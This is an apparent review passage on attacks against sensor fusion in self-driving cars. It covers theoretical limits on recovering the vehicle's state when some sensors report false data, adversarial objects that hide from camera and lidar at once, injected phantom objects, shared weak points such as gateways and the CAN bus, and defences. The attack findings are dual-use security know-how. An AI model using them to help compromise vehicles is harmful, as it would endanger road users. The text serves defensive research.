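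$$x(t+1) = Ax(t), \qquad y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t).$$

Here $x$ is the state, such as position and speed, and $y$ contains the readings of $p$ sensors. The matrix $A$ describes how the state changes, and $C$ describes what the sensors measure. The vector $e$ contains the false part of each reading, which is zero for sensors that are not under attack. Fawzi and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee exact recovery of the state unless fewer than $p/2$ sensors are under attack. For almost all choices of $A$ and $C$, the state can be recovered exactly with any number of attacked sensors below that limit, once the system has collected enough readings.

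The limit exists because the same data can fit more than one state. Suppose two states produce readings that differ in only four sensors, and an attacker may control any two. The data could then fit both states equally well, with two of the four sensors false if the vehicle is in one state and the other two false if it is in the other. A system can therefore tolerate $q$ false sensors only if any two states produce different readings in more than $2q$ sensors over the period.

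This condition can be stricter than a limit based only on the number of sensors. Suppose a car has three sensors for its position along the road and two for its speed. The general limit for five sensors would allow two false ones. But a constant error in position does not affect speed, so only the three position sensors can reveal it, and the car can tolerate only one false sensor. This ordinary arrangement is one of the exceptions to "almost all" because the speed sensors do not measure position.

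The theorem assumes a linear system that the defender knows exactly, with known commands and no noise. It also assumes that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout but can make them report anything. Real readings are noisy, and a car stops behaving linearly when its tyres approach their limit of grip. For a related problem, *Robust State Estimation against Sparse Integrity Attacks* (2016) finds that an estimator cannot be robust once false sensors outnumber genuine ones. The best possible method searches for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the data, which in general takes too long to compute for large systems. Fawzi and colleagues offer a faster method, but it may tolerate fewer false sensors.

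The limit describes the worst case, so false data from most of the sensors may still be detectable. Fawzi and colleagues note that a defender could also use prior knowledge of which states are possible, as a plausibility check does. In the speed example, a car travelling at 50 km/h cannot reach 72 km/h a tenth of a second later, because that would need an acceleration of about 61 m/s². The check would therefore reject the 72 km/h reported by most of the sensors, but it would not reject a false speed that rose gradually.

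A defender who knows that certain sensors are secure does not need them to be a majority. In *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems*, Tian, Li and Zhong (2026) use secure sensors to calculate which readings the suspect sensors could produce normally, allowing for bounded noise, and which they could produce if an attacker controlled particular sensors. While these two sets overlap, the attack may go undetected. The method makes small changes to the vehicle's commands to push the sets apart, and the researchers prove that detection is certain once the sets no longer overlap. They tested the method in simulations of a drone receiving false satellite and lidar data. The guarantee holds only if the sensors assumed to be secure really are.

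### Evidence from tests on several sensors

The 2021 study by Cao and colleagues tested whether one physical object could evade detection by a camera and a lidar at the same time. They assumed the attacker knew the fusion software completely but had no access to the car. The attacker placed a specially shaped object, such as a traffic cone, in the road. Its shape affected both the image and the lidar points, and the neural networks for both sensors failed to detect it.

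| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Recorded road scenes, with software from Apollo and Autoware.AI | Undetected in over 90% |
| Real lidar on a vehicle | Undetected by the lidar software in 107 of 108 frames |
| Real camera and lidar on a miniature road | Undetected by both at 17 or 18 of 20 positions |
| Simulated drives with Apollo at 30 km/h | Collision in all 100 runs, against none with a normal cone |

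Before fusion, both networks missed the cone in every frame of the simulated drives. A cross-sensor check on detected objects would have found no disagreement, because neither network's list contained the cone.

Cao and colleagues did not test a full-size car driving itself. They studied only fusion that combines finished detections by fixed rules, so the results may not apply to neural networks that fuse the data earlier. Of the defences they tried, smoothing the input worked best without harming normal detection, but the attack still succeeded 66 per cent of the time. Retraining one of the networks on objects like those used in the attack left the success rate at 69 per cent. The researchers suggested adding radar or sensors at other positions, which might make the attack harder but would not rule it out.

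The lidar was working correctly, since the cone still reflected its light. A check that reacts to any solid obstacle, without needing to recognise it, might therefore find what the networks missed. The simpler backup in the monitor by Aslam and colleagues works this way.

In the 2026 simulation mentioned earlier, Khan studied phantom objects instead of hidden ones. The simulation added a false car or pedestrian to each of 400 recorded scenes, with matching camera and lidar data. The perception software accepted 176 of 200 false cars and 166 of 200 false pedestrians, or 85.5 per cent overall. Khan assumed an attacker near the road who had equipment for deceiving both sensors and an estimate of how the two were aligned. But the simulation inserted the false data directly into the recordings, on the assumption that the physical deception had worked.

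That 85.5 per cent is weak evidence about cross-sensor checks. The final detector was PointPillars, a network designed for lidar data, and Khan gives no success rate for the false lidar data alone. The matching image may therefore have contributed little. The test also treated each scene separately and included no runtime checks, such as one for a missing shadow or an object with no earlier detections.

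*The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 studies of attacks on perception, most of which concern a single sensor. It also describes work by Zhu and colleagues in which physical objects interfered with camera, lidar and radar together. Sixteen of the 48 studies proposed defences based on several sensors, often without testing them against coordinated attacks. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that only 4 of 59 attacks had been tested against sensor fusion. Researchers thus often recommend redundancy without measuring how well it works against an attacker who expects it.

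### Deceiving sensors or controlling what they share

An attacker who deceives two sensors separately needs suitable equipment for each and a clear path to both. The false signals must match in place and time while the car moves, and sunlight or sensor noise can disturb either signal. If each falsification independently succeeded in 90 per cent of frames, both would succeed in ten consecutive frames 12 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for one sensor. A single object that affects both sensors avoids the timing problem, which is one reason Cao and colleagues studied such objects.

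An attacker inside a shared computer or network does not face these physical difficulties. Software that can alter every sensor message can make the values agree exactly, and weather doesn't affect them. Several separate sensors may then have one point of failure:

| Shared part | What may be false together |
|---|---|
| Object in the road | Every sensor's detection of it |
| Master clock | The timing of every frame |
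| Internal network | Every unauthenticated message on it |
| Fusion computer | All inputs, and the result of the comparison |
| Supplier or update system | All sensors that receive the same software |

The limit of half the sensors therefore applies to parts that an attacker would have to compromise separately. If five sensors send their data through one gateway that can alter it, an attacker who controls the gateway can falsify the data from all five.

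A shared network can also help an attacker who controls only one sensor. Ivanov, Pajic and Lee argue in *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion* (2014) that an attacker's capabilities depend on how much it knows about the genuine readings. In *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion for Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016), they point out that a shared bus delivers every message to every device. A compromised sensor can therefore receive the genuine readings and send false ones that appear consistent with them. Voting still limits the damage while false sensors are in the minority, because every value that Marzullo's method accepts then lies between the lowest and highest genuine readings, including their error margins. If the genuine sensors are precise, the attacker has little room to distort the result.

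An attacker with internal access may not need to falsify sensor data. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of resilience in computer-controlled machines, notes that message injection on the CAN bus can override a vehicle's control signals directly. Comparing sensors would not prevent this, since the readings may all be genuine. The defence then has to come from limits in the steering and brake controllers, or from comparing the car's motion with the commands the software meant to send.

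### What developers say about independent sensing

In the early 2020s, Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving technology, promoted a design it called True Redundancy. One perception system used only cameras and another used radar and lidar, and each was meant to support driving by itself. Because the design does not fuse all the data at the start, a false lidar reading cannot alter what the camera system detects. The separate tracks that the Duke researchers proposed have the same purpose.

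Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, combines several kinds of sensor. In 2021, Cao and colleagues listed Waymo, Pony.ai and Baidu among the developers that fuse results from different sensors, citing the developers' own web pages.

Such descriptions are good evidence that a car does not depend on one type of sensor, and Mobileye's also specifies where its systems are separated. They are much weaker evidence that the systems are independent, because two perception systems may share a power supply, a clock, a map or the computer that chooses between them, and may fail on the same unusual object. To assess independence, an outsider would need to know what the systems share and how often both fail at once. Even a very low rate of joint failure in ordinary driving would not show how the systems respond to an attack, because ordinary driving includes few objects designed to deceive both.

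### Separate networks, authentication and other vehicles

Putting camera and lidar on separate networks prevents a compromised device on one from injecting messages on the other. The separation ends at the gateway or computer that receives data from both, and the defender has to trust that device. A stronger design gives a second computer its own connection to at least one sensor and its own way to apply the brakes. The openpilot simulations showed how much an independent sensor can help emergency braking.

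Authentication prevents one device from impersonating another if each sensor has its own key. If the sensors share one key, a compromised camera could sign false lidar messages. Separate keys do not protect against malicious changes made in the supply chain. Hallyburton and colleagues warn that such changes lie inside the usual cryptographic protection, so the sensor signs its own false data.

*Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* suggests defending against such attacks with attestation, in which secure hardware checks a sensor's output for tampering before the detection software uses it. The defender then has to trust that hardware and its maker. Attestation also cannot establish that the light or radio waves entering the sensor were genuine. As an alternative, the paper suggests using sensors that an attacker would have to deceive in different ways.

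Other vehicles can report what they observe from different positions, using sensors that an attacker near one car may not reach. *Secure Estimation and Attack Isolation for Connected and Automated Driving* (2021) shows that a car can reconstruct a vehicle's state from such reports if fewer than half of them are false at any moment. If five cars report the position of a stopped lorry, for example, the car can still locate it when two of the reports are false. Unlike the theorem by Fawzi and colleagues, this result holds even if the false sources change from one moment to the next.

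The count is meaningful only if the five reports come from five different vehicles, so it depends on a trustworthy system for issuing vehicle identities. It also depends on the vehicles not sharing a weakness. In tests by Cao and colleagues, objects designed to deceive one fusion program also deceived others about 75 per cent of the time. Five cars with the same perception software might all miss the same cone, and their agreement would then be little stronger evidence than one report.

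A car can check incoming reports against its own sensors, but *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* notes that this check fails if the attacker has falsified both. If only one report is available and it contradicts the car's sensors, the comparison cannot show which source is false.
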